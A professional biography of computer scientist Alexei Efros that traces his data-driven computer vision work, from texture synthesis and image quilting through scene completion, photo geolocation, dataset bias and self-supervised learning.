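# Alexei (Alyosha) Efros: a professional biography

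## Education and early research: Utah, Berkeley and Oxford, to 2004

Alexei A. Efros, known as Alyosha, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He works in computer vision, the study of how machines can extract information from images and video, and in computer graphics, the study of how to make images by computer. Much of his research belongs to both fields, since many of his programs analyse photographs to make new ones. The outline below follows the 2026 biography in *Computer Graphics Achievement Award*, from ACM SIGGRAPH, the main professional society for computer graphics. The date of birth comes from the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Alexei Efros*.

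- 9 April 1975: born in Leningrad, now St Petersburg
- 1997: bachelor's degree in computer science, University of Utah
- 1999 and 2003: master's degree and doctorate, University of California, Berkeley
- 2003 to 2004: research fellow, University of Oxford
- 2004 to 2013: faculty member, Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh
- 2013 to the present: professor at Berkeley

Most of his early work depends on a choice between two ways of using examples. In a parametric method, the researcher picks a formula with a fixed set of adjustable numbers (the parameters), fits those numbers to the examples and then discards the examples. A parametric model of grass might consist of a few hundred statistics about how often edges of each size and direction occur. A data-driven, or non-parametric, method keeps the examples and looks them up when needed. The simplest lookup finds the nearest neighbour, which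 is the stored example most similar to a query under a chosen measure of distance. Parametric models are compact and quick to use, but they lose any detail the formula can't represent. Data-driven methods keep that detail but need more storage and search time, and they work poorly when no stored example resembles the query. The Guggenheim Foundation's *Alexei A. Efros* describes his interest as problems that are very hard to model parametrically but come with plenty of data.

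### Leningrad and Utah

Efros's father, also named Alexei, was a physicist at the Ioffe Physico-Technical Institute in Leningrad. In *All The Pretty Pictures*, a 2017 interview in Communications of the ACM, the younger Efros recalled reading a book on assembly-language programming for the PDP-11, an American minicomputer, when he was 12 and had no computer to try it on. Before the family emigrated, he got a Soviet computer, the Elektronika BK-0010. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Computing Pioneer Helping AI See*, it had no external storage and overheated every few hours, so to play a game he had to write the code, get it working and play before the computer shut down.

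He came to the United States at 14, so he moved between April 1989 and April 1990. Quanta Magazine says the family moved to California in the 1980s, while other biographical accounts say they settled in Salt Lake City in 1991. Both can be right if they went to California in 1989 and later settled in Utah, though neither account describes two moves. They certainly ended up in Utah. The *Alexei L. Efros Homepage* lists the father as a Distinguished Professor of Physics at the University of Utah, and the son was doing research there while still in high school.

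That research began when he walked into the computer science department and asked to see the chairman, Tom Henderson, who offered him work on a robot. The bibliography *Alexei A. Efros* lists a first publication in 1994, on biologically based control for autonomous systems, a robotics paper in 1996 and one on sensing for mobile robots in 1999. He had seriously considered studying theatre instead of computer science, and applied to Carnegie Mellon because it was strong in both. He told Communications of the ACM that his immigrant family could not afford the tuition, and at Utah computer science was much stronger than theatre.

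Efros chose computer vision partly by elimination. In high school he wanted to "solve AI", but decided that was too hard and that language was too high-level. He settled on vision, reasoning that it had to be easy because almost all animals have it. He has also had poor eyesight from birth and cannot drive. He told Quanta Magazine that this was never why he chose the field, but that using memory to fill the gaps in what he saw gave him the intuition that seeing "might be less about the pixels and more about the memory". He may have tidied this account in retrospect, but the intuition describes the algorithms he wrote at Berkeley rather well.

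### Growing texture one pixel at a time

At Berkeley, Efros joined the group of Jitendra Malik, who supervised his doctorate. His first widely known result, with Thomas Leung, also at Berkeley, was a method for texture synthesis, which means making new image area that looks like a given sample, such as more brick wall from a photo of bricks. The leading methods then were largely statistical. In 1995, David Heeger and James Bergen started from random noise and adjusted it until certain summary statistics matched those of the sample. This worked for irregular textures such as granite but failed for bricks, because the statistics did not capture how neighboring bricks fit together. Eero Simoncelli and Javier Portilla later added statistics about pairs of measurements, which gave much better results but still lost fine detail on highly structured patterns.

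Efros and Leung took the idea for *Texture Synthesis by Non-parametric Sampling* (1999) from a method for generating text. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a way to generate English-sounding sentences using a large book and a record of how often each letter follows every short run of letters in it. The process starts with a few letters, draws the next one at random according to those frequencies, moves along by one letter and repeats. Efros has since compared this method to repeatedly pressing the predictive-text key on a phone.

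Efros and Leung applied this to images by treating each pixel as a letter and the square of pixels around it as the preceding text. A table of frequencies would be too large to build. Even a window of 5 by 5 pixels has 24 neighbours around its centre, and with 256 grey levels each, they can form more than 10^57 different contexts. Instead, to choose each pixel, their program searches the sample image for places that look like the current context.

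1. Copy a random 3-by-3 piece of the sample onto an empty canvas. This is the seed.
2. Take an empty pixel on the border of the filled area and draw the window around it. Only some of the pixels in that window have values yet.
3. Compare those known pixels with the corresponding pixels around every position in the sample.
4. Keep every position that fits nearly as well as the best one.
5. Choose one of these at random, copy its centre pixel onto the canvas, and go back to step 2.

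Aguerrebere, Gousseau and Tartavel (2013), in *Exemplar-Based Texture Synthesis*, rebuilt the program from the original description and set out its formulas. Write A for the sample, B for the new image, p for the pixel to fill and p′ for a candidate position in the sample. The distance between the two neighbourhoods is

d(p, p′) = Σ G(i) · (A(p′ + i) − B(p + i))² / Σ G(i),

where i runs over the positions in the window that already have values. The weight G(i) is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that is highest at the centre of the window. Its spread is the window width divided by 6.4. In an 11-pixel window, a mismatch right beside the centre therefore counts almost sixty times as much as an equal mismatch at the middle of an edge, which is how the method protects fine local structure. Dividing by the total weight keeps the measure fair when much of the window is still empty.

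A patch is a candidate if its distance is at most (1 + ε) times the smallest distance found, with the tolerance ε set to 0.1. If the four closest patches have distances of 50, 53, 55 and 58, the limit is 55, and the program picks one of the first three with equal probability. If two of those three have a dark centre and one has a light centre, the new pixel has a two in three chance of being dark.

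The user sets only the width of the window, and a wider window gives a more orderly texture. Efros and Leung showed this by synthesizing texture from a picture of scattered rings, using windows 5, 11, 15 and 23 pixels wide. At 5 pixels the window was too small to hold a ring, so the output contained only curved fragments. At 11 the rings were whole but randomly placed. At 15 they began to be spaced apart, and at 23 the window was wide enough to include the spacing between rings, so the output was almost regular.

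The program can start from any set of filled pixels, so it can also fill holes of any shape by working inward from the edge. Efros and Leung suggested using it to remove foreground objects and to fill in parts of a 3D reconstruction that no camera had captured.

The method has a theoretical weakness. The program chooses each pixel from a half-empty window and never revises it, so nothing guarantees that the pixel will still look right once the rest of the window fills up. Efros and Leung tried revising the finished image with Gibbs sampling, a slow method that repeatedly redraws pixels based on their neighbours, but it improved most textures very little. They also reported that the program sometimes moved into a wrong part of the sample and began "growing garbage", and sometimes got stuck in one place and copied the original verbatim. They described both failures as occasional and usually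 fixable with a larger sample.

Aguerrebere and colleagues found that the failures were very common. They coloured each output pixel by its original position in the sample, so copied regions appeared as smooth patches of colour. In one test, with a 99-by-99 sample and a 9-pixel window, they tried tolerances of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Low values gave good pictures that were essentially pieces of the sample stitched together, and the highest gave noise. The original setting of 0.1 was the best compromise. The method produced much that was really new only for two-tone and small-scale textures. They concluded that for most other textures it is hardly possible to choose settings that avoid both faults.

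The formula helps to explain why. When all the known pixels in a window come from one place in the sample, that place matches with a distance of zero. Ten per cent more than zero is still zero, so the program must keep copying from that place unless the same arrangement occurs elsewhere in the sample.

### Image quilting

As a summer intern at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories in Cambridge, Massachusetts, Efros worked with William Freeman on a faster method of texture synthesis. In *Image Quilting for Texture Synthesis and Transfer* (2001), they observed that in most complex textures, very few pixels could plausibly take more than one value. Once part of a circle has been drawn, for example, it determines the rest. Searching the whole sample for each of those determined pixels is wasteful, so they copied square blocks instead.

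The program lays blocks from left to right and top to bottom, each overlapping its neighbours by a sixth of its width. For each position, it finds the blocks in the sample whose edges agree with the blocks already laid, again to within 0.1 times the error of the best match, and picks one at random. A straight join would still show, so the program joins the blocks along the ragged line through the overlap where they differ least.

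To find a vertical cut, it first computes the squared difference e(i, j) between the two blocks at each row i and column j of the overlap. Then it works down the rows, adding up the cheapest way to reach each cell:

E(i, j) = e(i, j) + min{E(i−1, j−1), E(i−1, j), E(i−1, j+1)}.

The three terms in the brackets are the cells diagonally and directly above. Suppose an overlap is three pixels wide and three high, with differences 4, 1, 6 in the top row, 3, 5, 2 in the middle and 7, 1, 4 at the bottom. The totals are then 4, 6 and 3 in the middle row and 11, 4 and 7 in the bottom row. The cut with the lowest total ends at the 4. From there it runs up to the right-hand column and then back to the middle column at the top, for a total of 1 + 2 + 1. A straight cut down the middle would total 7. This method, dynamic programming, finds the best path without listing them all.

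Quilting is faster because it needs far fewer searches. With a block 36 pixels wide and an overlap of 6, each search adds about 900 new pixels, whereas the 1999 method needed a search for every pixel. Efros and Freeman reported times between 15 seconds and several minutes per image in unoptimized code, with results equal to or better than the older method's and less risk of producing garbage. Quilting's faults were chiefly visible repetition and distorted boundaries, which they attributed to samples with too little variety. The 1999 program mostly pasted whole regions anyway, so Aguerrebere and colleagues later argued that it makes sense to paste them explicitly, as quilting does.

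Quilting also allowed texture transfer, in which the program renders one image in the material of another. Each block must fit its neighbours and also match a target picture in some quantity such as brightness, so the program minimizes α times the overlap error plus (1 − α) times the error against the target. Efros and Freeman used this to make a man's face out of rice, with bright grains where the face was bright, and to redraw a photograph with the lines of a Picasso drawing. When one pass was not enough, they made three to five, shrinking the blocks by a third each time and raising α from 0.1 to 0.9, so that the early passes established the likeness and the later ones refined the texture.

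### Precursors, a parallel discovery and Photoshop

Researchers elsewhere had pursued similar ideas. Efros and Freeman reported that they had recently learned of a nearly identical pixel-by-pixel algorithm in D. D. Garber's 1981 doctoral thesis at the University of Southern California. Garber had dropped it because the computers of the time could not run it. In 1993, Kris Popat and Rosalind Picard, whom Efros and Leung cited, had also tried to extend Shannon's scheme to two dimensions, using clusters of similar neighbourhoods instead of a direct search.

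Li-Yi Wei and Marc Levoy of Stanford published a closer method in 2000, which many readers took for a derivative of the Berkeley work. Wei disputes this in *Historical Notes on Texture Synthesis*. He says his project began in a Stanford class in 1998 and grew out of Popat and Picard's papers, and that he had published a version that searched a tree of stored neighbourhoods in 1999, before he saw Efros and Leung's paper. Searching more and more of the tree led him to exhaustive search, and he was "shocked by the similarity" when he found Efros and Leung's method while collecting citations. Wei is an interested party, but the 1999 publication is good evidence, and Aguerrebere and colleagues also treat the two methods as independent. Wei and Levoy used a neighbourhood of fixed shape and always took the single best match, whereas Efros and Leung used whatever pixels were known and chose at random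 among close matches. Wei and Levoy's approach was easier to speed up and kept animations steady from frame to frame. Wei credits Efros and Leung's paper with inspiring two of the applications in his own, synthesizing moving textures and replacing one texture with another.

The best-known product in this line is "content-aware fill" in Adobe Photoshop, which lets a user erase part of a photograph and have the program generate a replacement. The feature descends from Efros's hole-filling technique, but Quanta Magazine's statement that Adobe adopted a version of that technique is imprecise about the algorithm. The companion essay *Technical Perspective* (2011) attributes the feature, introduced in Photoshop CS5, to *PatchMatch* (Barnes, Shechtman and colleagues, 2009). The web page for *Space-Time Video Completion* (Wexler, Shechtman and Irani, 2004) states that the method in that paper is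 also part of the feature.

The two claims are compatible, as *The Patchmatch Randomized Matching Algorithm For Image Manipulation*, a later account by the PatchMatch team, shows. It begins with Efros and Leung, whose one-way filling order could leave large holes inconsistent. Wexler and colleagues treated the whole hole as one optimization problem and repeatedly revised all its pixels together until every patch had a good match elsewhere. This gave better results but took minutes. PatchMatch removed the delay. It first gives every patch a random match, and in a large image a few of these guesses will be good. For each patch, it then tries the neighboring patch's match, shifted by one pixel, followed by a handful of random positions at shrinking distances. Four or five passes usually suffice, and the search runs 20 to 100 times faster than earlier ones. Photoshop therefore took from Efros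 the principle of filling a hole with pixels from places whose surroundings match, while the procedure that made it a usable tool came from others. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2017) also says texture synthesis is widely used in the film industry.

### Human motion, the thesis and Oxford

Efros next tried the same approach on video. "Recognizing Action at a Distance" (2003), written with Alexander Berg, Greg Mori and Malik, dealt with footage in which a whole person may be only 30 pixels tall, as in a television broadcast of a football match. At that size, elbows and knees are not visible, so one cannot fit a model of the body to them, and only a rough pattern of movement remains.

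In *Action Recognition and Synthesis*, Berg describes how the program keeps the figure centred in a small frame and computes the optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved since the previous frame. The flow is very noisy on such small figures, so the program treats it as a coarse pattern. It splits the flow into separate channels for leftward, rightward, upward and downward motion, then blurs each one. Without this split, blurring would make the motions of a leg swinging left and one swinging right cancel out. To name an action, the program compares the blurred channels over a short stretch of time with a library of labelled clips and takes the label of the closest match. The four researchers tested it on ballet, tennis and football.

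Because the program retrieves actual footage, it can return more than a label. If the stored clips are marked with stick-figure skeletons, it can transfer them to the new figure, giving a rough body pose without a model of the body. The group also produced new video. In "Do as I Do", the program matches one person's movements to frames of another, who then appears to imitate the first. In "Do as I Say", it chooses clips to match a list of commands. A companion report, co-written with Ashley Eden, describes work on smoothing the joins where the limbs were large enough to see.

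The two lines of work form the two parts of his doctoral thesis, "Data-driven Approaches for Texture and Motion" (2003). In it he argues that, with enough images and computing power, data can represent a phenomenon without an explicit model. He explains a new patch of grass using pieces of existing grass images, and a new tennis stroke using pieces of stored tennis footage. He used little data by later standards, a single photograph for texture and a modest set of clips for motion.

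After his doctorate, Efros spent a year as a research fellow in the Robotics Research Group at Oxford, where he worked with Andrew Zisserman. Their joint work with Josef Sivic, Bryan Russell and Freeman appeared in 2005, after Efros had left for Pittsburgh. They published it first as a report dated 25 February, *Discovering object categories in image collections* (Sivic, Russell and colleagues, 2005), and that October as a conference paper, *Discovering objects and their location in images*. They studied whether a program could discover what kinds of object appear in a collection of unlabelled photographs.

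Again the method came from text. Probabilistic latent semantic analysis is a statistical model that finds topics in a collection of documents from word counts alone, ignoring word order. It assumes that the chance of meeting word w in document d is

P(w | d) = Σ P(w | z) · P(z | d),

summed over a fixed number of hidden topics z. Sivic and colleagues replaced documents with images, words with small image regions of recurring types, and topics with object categories. A photo of a car in a street then becomes a mixture of a "car" topic and a "street" topic, and the regions that belong mostly to the first show roughly where the car is. This is a parametric model, unlike the texture and motion programs, so Efros was not a purist about lookup. Ignoring the order of words costs more in images than in text, because the layout of an object's parts goes with it. The group restored a little of it by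 adding "doublets", pairs of regions that tend to occur side by side, and these gave cleaner outlines. They also compared their results with those of a supervised method on new images containing one object each.

*Using Multiple Segmentations to Discover Objects and their Extent in Image Collections* (Russell, Efros and colleagues, 2006), a follow-up by the same five researchers, directly addressed the problem of finding objects' outlines. Because no automatic method for dividing an image into regions is reliable, the program divides each image in several different ways, learns object classes from the resulting regions, and then uses those classes to decide which regions were right. It found many familiar objects in three image collections, still without labels.

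## Carnegie Mellon, 2004 to 2013: using very large photo collections

In 2004 Efros moved to Pittsburgh as an assistant professor, jointly in Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute and Computer Science Department. From 2007 he also regularly visited WILLOW, a computer vision group in Paris run by the research institute Inria and the École Normale Supérieure. ACM SIGGRAPH's *SIGGRAPH 2010 Significant New Researcher Award* (2010) lists him at those two institutions in 2009. In the slides for a 2011 lecture, *The Promise and Peril of Big Data*, he gave his affiliation as Carnegie Mellon for the school year and Inria for the summer.

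### Depth from one photograph

Efros and the roboticist Martial Hebert supervised Derek Hoiem, a doctoral student who tried to recover the layout of a scene from a single photo. Geometry alone cannot do this, because many different scenes could produce the same picture. Their program in "Automatic Photo Pop-up" (2005) therefore learns from hand-labelled photos how ground, upright surfaces and sky usually look and where in the picture they usually lie. It labels the regions of a new outdoor photo, finds the line where upright surfaces meet the ground, and folds the photo along that line like a page of a pop-up book. This produces a crude 3D model that a viewer can move around in.

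"Putting Objects in Perspective" (2006), which won the best-paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, used the same kind of reasoning to find cars and pedestrians. On flat ground, with a level camera, an object's real height is roughly

camera height × (object's height in the image) / (distance in the image from its base to the horizon).

If the camera is 1.6 metres above the ground and the horizon is 100 pixels above the base of a candidate pedestrian, a figure 106 pixels tall would be a person 1.7 metres tall, which is plausible. A figure 30 pixels tall would be a person under half a metre tall, so the detection is probably false. The horizon is not given in advance, so the program estimates the objects, the surfaces and the camera's position together. A few confident detections help to locate the horizon, which then lowers the program's confidence in detections of implausible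 size.

### Scene completion

Efros's texture programs could fill a hole only with material from the same photograph. This was enough for grass, but not for a missing roof if the photograph showed no other roof. Efros and his doctoral student James Hays therefore filled holes with material from other people's photographs. *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs* (Hays and Efros, 2007) used about 2.3 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, mostly landscapes, travel pictures and city views. The images did not need labels. The program works in five steps.

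1. Summarize the known part of the damaged photo with "gist", a descriptor that records the strength of edges in six directions and at five scales for each cell of a 4-by-4 grid. This gives 480 numbers, to which the program adds the rough colour of each cell.
2. Find the 200 scenes in the collection with the closest summaries, giving gist about twice the weight of colour.
3. Slide each of these over the hole at three sizes and compare the pixels within 80 pixels of the hole's edge. Keep the best placement, with a penalty for large shifts.
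4. Cut out the needed region along a good seam and blend it in.
5. Score the results on how well the scene, the local surroundings, the texture and the seam match, and show the user the best 20.

One passage of the paper gives 60 matching scenes, but the detailed description and a later lecture by Hays, in *Big Data*, both give 200.

The program uses Poisson blending, which keeps the changes from each pixel to the next inside the pasted region and shifts its colours to match the surroundings. People rarely notice a gradual colour shift but do notice a smear where the seam crosses strong detail, so the program ignores differences in brightness and cuts where the pixel-to-pixel changes in the two pictures agree best. Efros and Freeman's image quilting had instead minimized the difference between the pixel values themselves. The whole process took about five minutes on 15 processors.

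The first attempt failed for lack of data. Efros told Communications of the ACM that he and Hays began with 20,000 images and got poor results, and that Hays then suggested they just keep downloading. The paper puts the failed collection at ten thousand images and reports a "qualitative leap" at one million. Gist measures edges, not meaning, so a lake and a car park may have similar summaries. Hays and Efros found that matches were reliable only when the distance between summaries was very small, and a small collection rarely contains a scene that close. The 200 best matches make up 1% of a collection of 20,000 images, but less than 0.01% of a collection of 2.3 million. The larger collection works because the number of meaningfully different scenes, unlike the number of possible images, is not astronomically large.

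To test the results, Hays and Efros took 51 photos and removed regions such as unwanted objects, storefronts and roads. The removed regions averaged 56,000 pixels in images of about half a megapixel. They made three versions of each photo: the original, their own completion, and a completion by an earlier method (Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama, 2003) that reuses texture from the same photo. Twenty people each saw 51 images, 17 of each type and never two versions of the same photo, and judged whether each was real. The participants knew that some images were real but not how many.

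| | Judged real, with unlimited time | Marked fake within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 87% | 3% |
| Scene completion | 37% | 34% |
| Earlier method | 10% | 69% |

Marc Levoy wrote in Communications of the ACM that one example looked seamless however closely one zoomed in. That example was better than most, since careful viewers caught most of the fakes. The ten-second figures are probably closer to how people look at holiday photos. The test also suited the new method, because the large holes often needed objects missing from the rest of the photo. The older approach did better on plain, uniform backgrounds, because another photo seldom has exactly the right texture. Scene completion also failed on unusual scenes, and it sometimes pasted in half an object because it did not identify where objects end.

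### Guessing where a photo was taken

*IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) extended the use of similar-looking scenes from filling in missing pixels to estimating where a photo was taken. Hays and Efros collected more than 6 million Flickr photos with GPS coordinates and place names, and dropped those with tags such as "birthday" or "concert". For a new photo, the program finds the closest matches on six measures, including gist, colour and local detail. It can return the location of the closest match or use the closest 120 to map likely locations.

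The method placed 16% of 237 test photos within 200 kilometres of their true location, which Carnegie Mellon University described as up to 30 times better than chance. About half of the successes matched the same landmark or view, and the other half relied on looser resemblances in architecture, vegetation or terrain. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon System Estimates Geographic Location of Photos* (2008) reports that the method wrongly matched the Sydney Opera House with a hotel in Mississippi, and the Eiffel Tower at dusk with the Statue of Liberty at dusk.

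Eight years later, Google researchers Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) tackled the same problem with *PlaNet*, a neural network and therefore a parametric method. They divided the earth into 26,263 cells, making them smaller where people take more photos, and trained the network on 91 million photos to predict which cell a photo was taken in.

Efros uses im2gps and Google's PlaNet as a lesson about data. Mihai's report from the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, quotes him on reviewing the Google paper. Efros said that he had asked for a comparison on equal data, and that the "fancy shmancy neural network was doing no better than simple nearest neighbor". Mihai mistakenly dates the Google work to 2008. Efros's slides for *Data, Data, Data… Watson, I need Data!* (2026) give 2008 for im2gps and 2016 for PlaNet.

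Weyand and colleagues concede in their February 2016 preprint that PlaNet had 14 times as much data, but the preprint contains no equal-data test. The conference version does, which fits Efros's account of his review. The table combines results from the conference version with those from *Revisiting IM2GPS in the Deep Learning Era* (Vo, Jacobs and Hays, 2017). It gives the percentage of the 237 photos that each method placed within a given distance of the true location. The figures for the 2008 version are approximate because Weyand and colleagues read them off a graph.

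| Method | Photos used | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| im2gps, 2008 | 6.5 million | – | 12.0 | 15.0 | 23.0 | 47.0 |
| im2gps, improved version | 6.5 million | 2.5 | 21.9 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 51.9 |
| PlaNet | 6.2 million | 6.3 | 18.1 | 30.0 | 45.6 | 65.8 |
| PlaNet | 91 million | 8.4 | 24.5 | 37.6 | 53.6 | 71.3 |
| Vo and colleagues, classifier | over 6 million | 6.8 | 21.9 | 34.6 | 49.4 | 63.7 |
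| Vo and colleagues, single nearest neighbour | over 6 million | 12.7 | 33.3 | 40.9 | 53.2 | 71.7 |

With similar amounts of data, the improved im2gps beat PlaNet at 25 and 200 kilometres and lost at the other three distances. It led by five photos at 200 kilometres and trailed by about 24 at 750. The improved version also goes beyond simple nearest neighbour by grouping the neighbours by location and training a small classifier for each group. The plain 2008 version lost to PlaNet at every distance for which it has a figure, even though it had the advantage of a collection from Flickr, like the test photos, while PlaNet's came from random websites and was noisier. Efros's statement is too strong as a description of this comparison.

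Later evidence is more favorable to him. Vo and colleagues trained a network to predict the right cell, as PlaNet does, and then used its internal features to look up similar photos in the same collection of 6 million. Copying the location of the single closest photo beat their own classifier at every distance, and at most distances it matched or beat the full PlaNet with 91 million photos. They suggest that a network cannot memorize the look of the whole world, whereas a lookup method stores it. On two larger test sets, however, classifiers with coarse cells were still more accurate at country and continent level. Weyand and colleagues had found a similar division when they looked up photos in PlaNet's smaller training set, using features from a different network. Lookup placed 9.3% of test photos within 1 kilometre, against 6.3% for the classifier, but only 23.6% within 200 kilometres,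 against 30.0%.

So nearest neighbour can match or beat a neural network on equal data, but in these tests it clearly did so only with features that a neural network had learned. The amount of data mattered a great deal, as PlaNet placed 37.6% of the photos within 200 kilometres when trained on 91 million images, but only 7.6% when trained on 900,000. Lookup can also need much more storage. For 6.2 million photos, the original im2gps features would take 577 gigabytes and learned features 1.5 gigabytes, while the whole PlaNet model takes 0.38 gigabytes.

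### Dataset bias

Vo and colleagues also tried adding 22 million photos from another Flickr collection. The im2gps photos made up less than a quarter of the combined set but supplied 53% of the closest matches, which the team attributed to the test photos coming from the same distribution. This is an example of dataset bias, the ways a collection of images differs from the visual world it is supposed to represent. Efros had studied the problem in 2011 with Antonio Torralba of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In his lecture that year, Efros contrasted Flickr's photos of Paris with Google Street View's. People photograph what they see on holiday and try to make it recognizable or interesting, so adding more of these photos does not produce a representative sample of the city.

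Torralba and Efros (2011) began *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a standard classifier to tell which of 12 image collections used in object recognition research an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some collections show single objects and others whole scenes, which could have explained the result, so they repeated the test on cropped objects. The classifier scored 61%, against 20% for guessing.

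In a second experiment, more directly relevant to practice, they trained programs to recognize an object on one dataset and tested them on six, using a score from 0 to 100 called average precision. When deciding whether an image contained a car, the programs averaged 53.4 if the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5 if they came from different ones, a fall of 48%. A program trained on Caltech 101 scored 96.9 on its own dataset and 26.7 on the others. One trained on PASCAL scored only 35.2 on its own dataset but 32.6 on the others, so it was the better car recognizer despite its lower score on its own dataset. Adding training images from other datasets often lowered a program's score on its own test set. Torralba and Efros complained that researchers made almost no effort to compare algorithms across datasets.

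Researchers have since built far larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp, which hold between 12 million and a billion images each. A modern network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. With six datasets, the network still reached 69.2%. As a control, Liu and He split one dataset at random into three, and the network did no better than chance on new images.

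They also repeated the cross-dataset test, using a self-supervised task because the collections share no labels. For each of the six datasets, training on that dataset gave the best result. Training on an equal mixture of all six, with the total number of images held constant, gave the best average. The gap that Torralba and Efros found therefore persists in much larger datasets, but the two experiments measure different things, so one can't say whether it has narrowed.

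It is less clear what the networks recognize. Liu and He argued that they detect more than technical traces such as compression, because accuracy stayed high when the images were blurred or had noise added, and was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) tried to identify the forms of bias by transforming the images to isolate different types of information. The answer seems to depend on the type of image. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that networks could also identify the source of chest X-rays with high accuracy, but they relied mainly on pixel intensity and texture, and anatomy was largely irrelevant.

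In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) dispute Liu and He's interpretation. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and shrinking them to a common size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. A network could reach high accuracy from these traces alone, even on computer-generated images with no meaningful content. They also point out that a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4% in Liu and He's tests, far above the human average, which would be odd if the task required understanding the pictures. When they grouped images by content, using features from a network less sensitive to such traces, the groups matched the datasets at close to chance.

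Their objection to the game is good, but the grouping test probably understates the differences in content. A program that sorts images into a few groups will pick out the largest divisions, such as animals and buildings. If both datasets contain animals and buildings, but in different proportions, the groups will not match the datasets even though the bias is real. The objection also does not remove the losses in the 2011 cross-dataset tests.

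### What makes Paris look like Paris

Efros also made use of differences between image collections. In "What Makes Paris Look like Paris?" (2012), Carl Doersch, Saurabh Singh, Abhinav Gupta, Josef Sivic and Efros looked for the small visual details that set one city apart from others. They used Street View images from Paris and 11 other cities, which avoided the bias toward monuments in tourists' photos. Doersch was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, and Sivic, Efros's collaborator from the Oxford year, was by then at WILLOW.

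A useful detail had to be frequent in Paris and rare elsewhere. That ruled out the Eiffel Tower, which appears in few street scenes, and pavement, which appears in nearly all of them but is also common in other cities. The program starts with thousands of random patches from the Paris images and looks up the nearest neighbours of each across all 12 cities. A patch becomes a candidate if most of its neighbours are also in Paris.

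This first search is crude because a fixed measure of distance treats every part of a patch as equally important, so two similar balconies may be rated as very different because one is in shadow. The program therefore trains a separate classifier for each candidate to distinguish its closest Paris matches from patches in the other cities. The classifier gives more weight to features that separate the Paris patches from the others, such as the pattern of a railing. The program then uses the classifier to find better matches in a part of the Paris collection it has not yet used, trains again on those, and repeats. Searching new images each time keeps the classifier from memorizing its first examples. Tomasz Malisiewicz and colleagues, including Efros, had described a related method in 2011 that trains one detector for each example of an object. Efros summed up the approach as asking "what is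 this like?" instead of "what is this?"

For Paris, the program picked out cast-iron balcony railings, windows with balustrades, street signs and lampposts. It found fewer convincing details in American cities, which the researchers attributed to a less consistent style of building.

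## Return to Berkeley, 2013 to 2026: self-supervised learning and image generation

In 2013 Efros returned to Berkeley, where Jitendra Malik, his doctoral supervisor, was still a professor. His group belongs to the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab (BAIR), which brings together the university's researchers in vision, robotics, language and machine learning.

In 2012, the year before Efros returned to Berkeley, a neural network clearly beat earlier methods at recognizing objects after training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos that people had labelled by hand. Researchers could also adapt such a network to another task by retraining it on the few thousand images they had for that task. The first stage, known as pre-training, relied on labels, and labelling the hundreds of billions of photos on the internet would have cost far too much. Efros's group tried to train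 equally useful networks without labels.

### Learning from unlabelled photos

Self-supervised learning hides part of the data and trains a model to predict it, so the hidden part serves as the label. Language researchers already did this with words, but pixels are harder to predict because the same object can produce a huge variety of them. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros therefore trained a network to predict only a position. Given two small patches from one photo, the network had to choose which of eight positions the second patch occupied around the first. Recognizing the object makes this task much easier, so they expected the network to learn about objects to solve it.

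The network could also find the answer from lines and textures that run from one patch into the next, so the researchers left a gap of about half a patch and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. They were surprised to find another shortcut in the colours. Camera lenses focus colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green part of the image shrinks toward the centre. The network could use the resulting colour fringe to locate a patch relative to the lens without recognizing anything in it. The researchers solved this problem by removing two of the three colour channels from each patch.

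After four weeks of training on ImageNet photos without their labels, the network chose the right position 38% of the time, about as often as people do, against 12.5% for guessing. The more important test was finding objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of labelled photos. The network scored 39.8 out of 100 without pre-training and 46.3 with it, a little under half the improvement needed to match the 54.2 scored by a similar network pre-trained with ImageNet labels. In estimating which way surfaces face, it did as well as the network pre-trained with labels, with an average error of 33.2 degrees against 33.3. Doersch and colleagues suggest this is because naming an object does not require much attention to its geometry. They also thank Malik "for putting gelato on the line", a reference to his bet with Efros over whether label-free pre-training would catch up on object detection by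 autumn 2015.

In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) blanked out up to a quarter of a photo and trained the network to predict the missing pixels. This meant predicting about 15,000 numbers per example instead of one position out of eight. Training took 14 hours. Many different things could fill a hole, so if the training penalizes the squared difference from the true pixels, the network does best by predicting the average of all the plausible fillings, which is a blur.

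On street scenes from Paris, their network filled holes with an average pixel error of 10.3%. Pasting in the nearest neighbour, the principle behind Efros's scene completion, gave 19.9% with hand-designed features and 15.1% with features from the new network. The network's own fills had an advantage on this measure because it was trained directly to reduce pixel error. The two nearest-neighbour results are a fairer comparison, since both methods pasted real patches, and they show that the learned features found better matches. Photoshop's content-aware fill was still slightly better where a hole needed only plain texture.

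Colouring a grey photo has the same averaging problem. An apple may be red, green or yellow, but the average of those colours is drab. In *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016), Zhang, Isola and Efros divided the range of colours into 313 classes and trained a network to predict the probability of each class at every pixel, giving extra weight to rare colours. Any colour photo can serve as a training example, with a grey copy as the input and the original colours as the target. Always choosing the most likely colour gave blotchy pictures, and averaging the colours by probability gave a sepia tint. They therefore exaggerated the differences between the probabilities before averaging, so that a 60 to 40 split between two colours becomes about 74 to 26.

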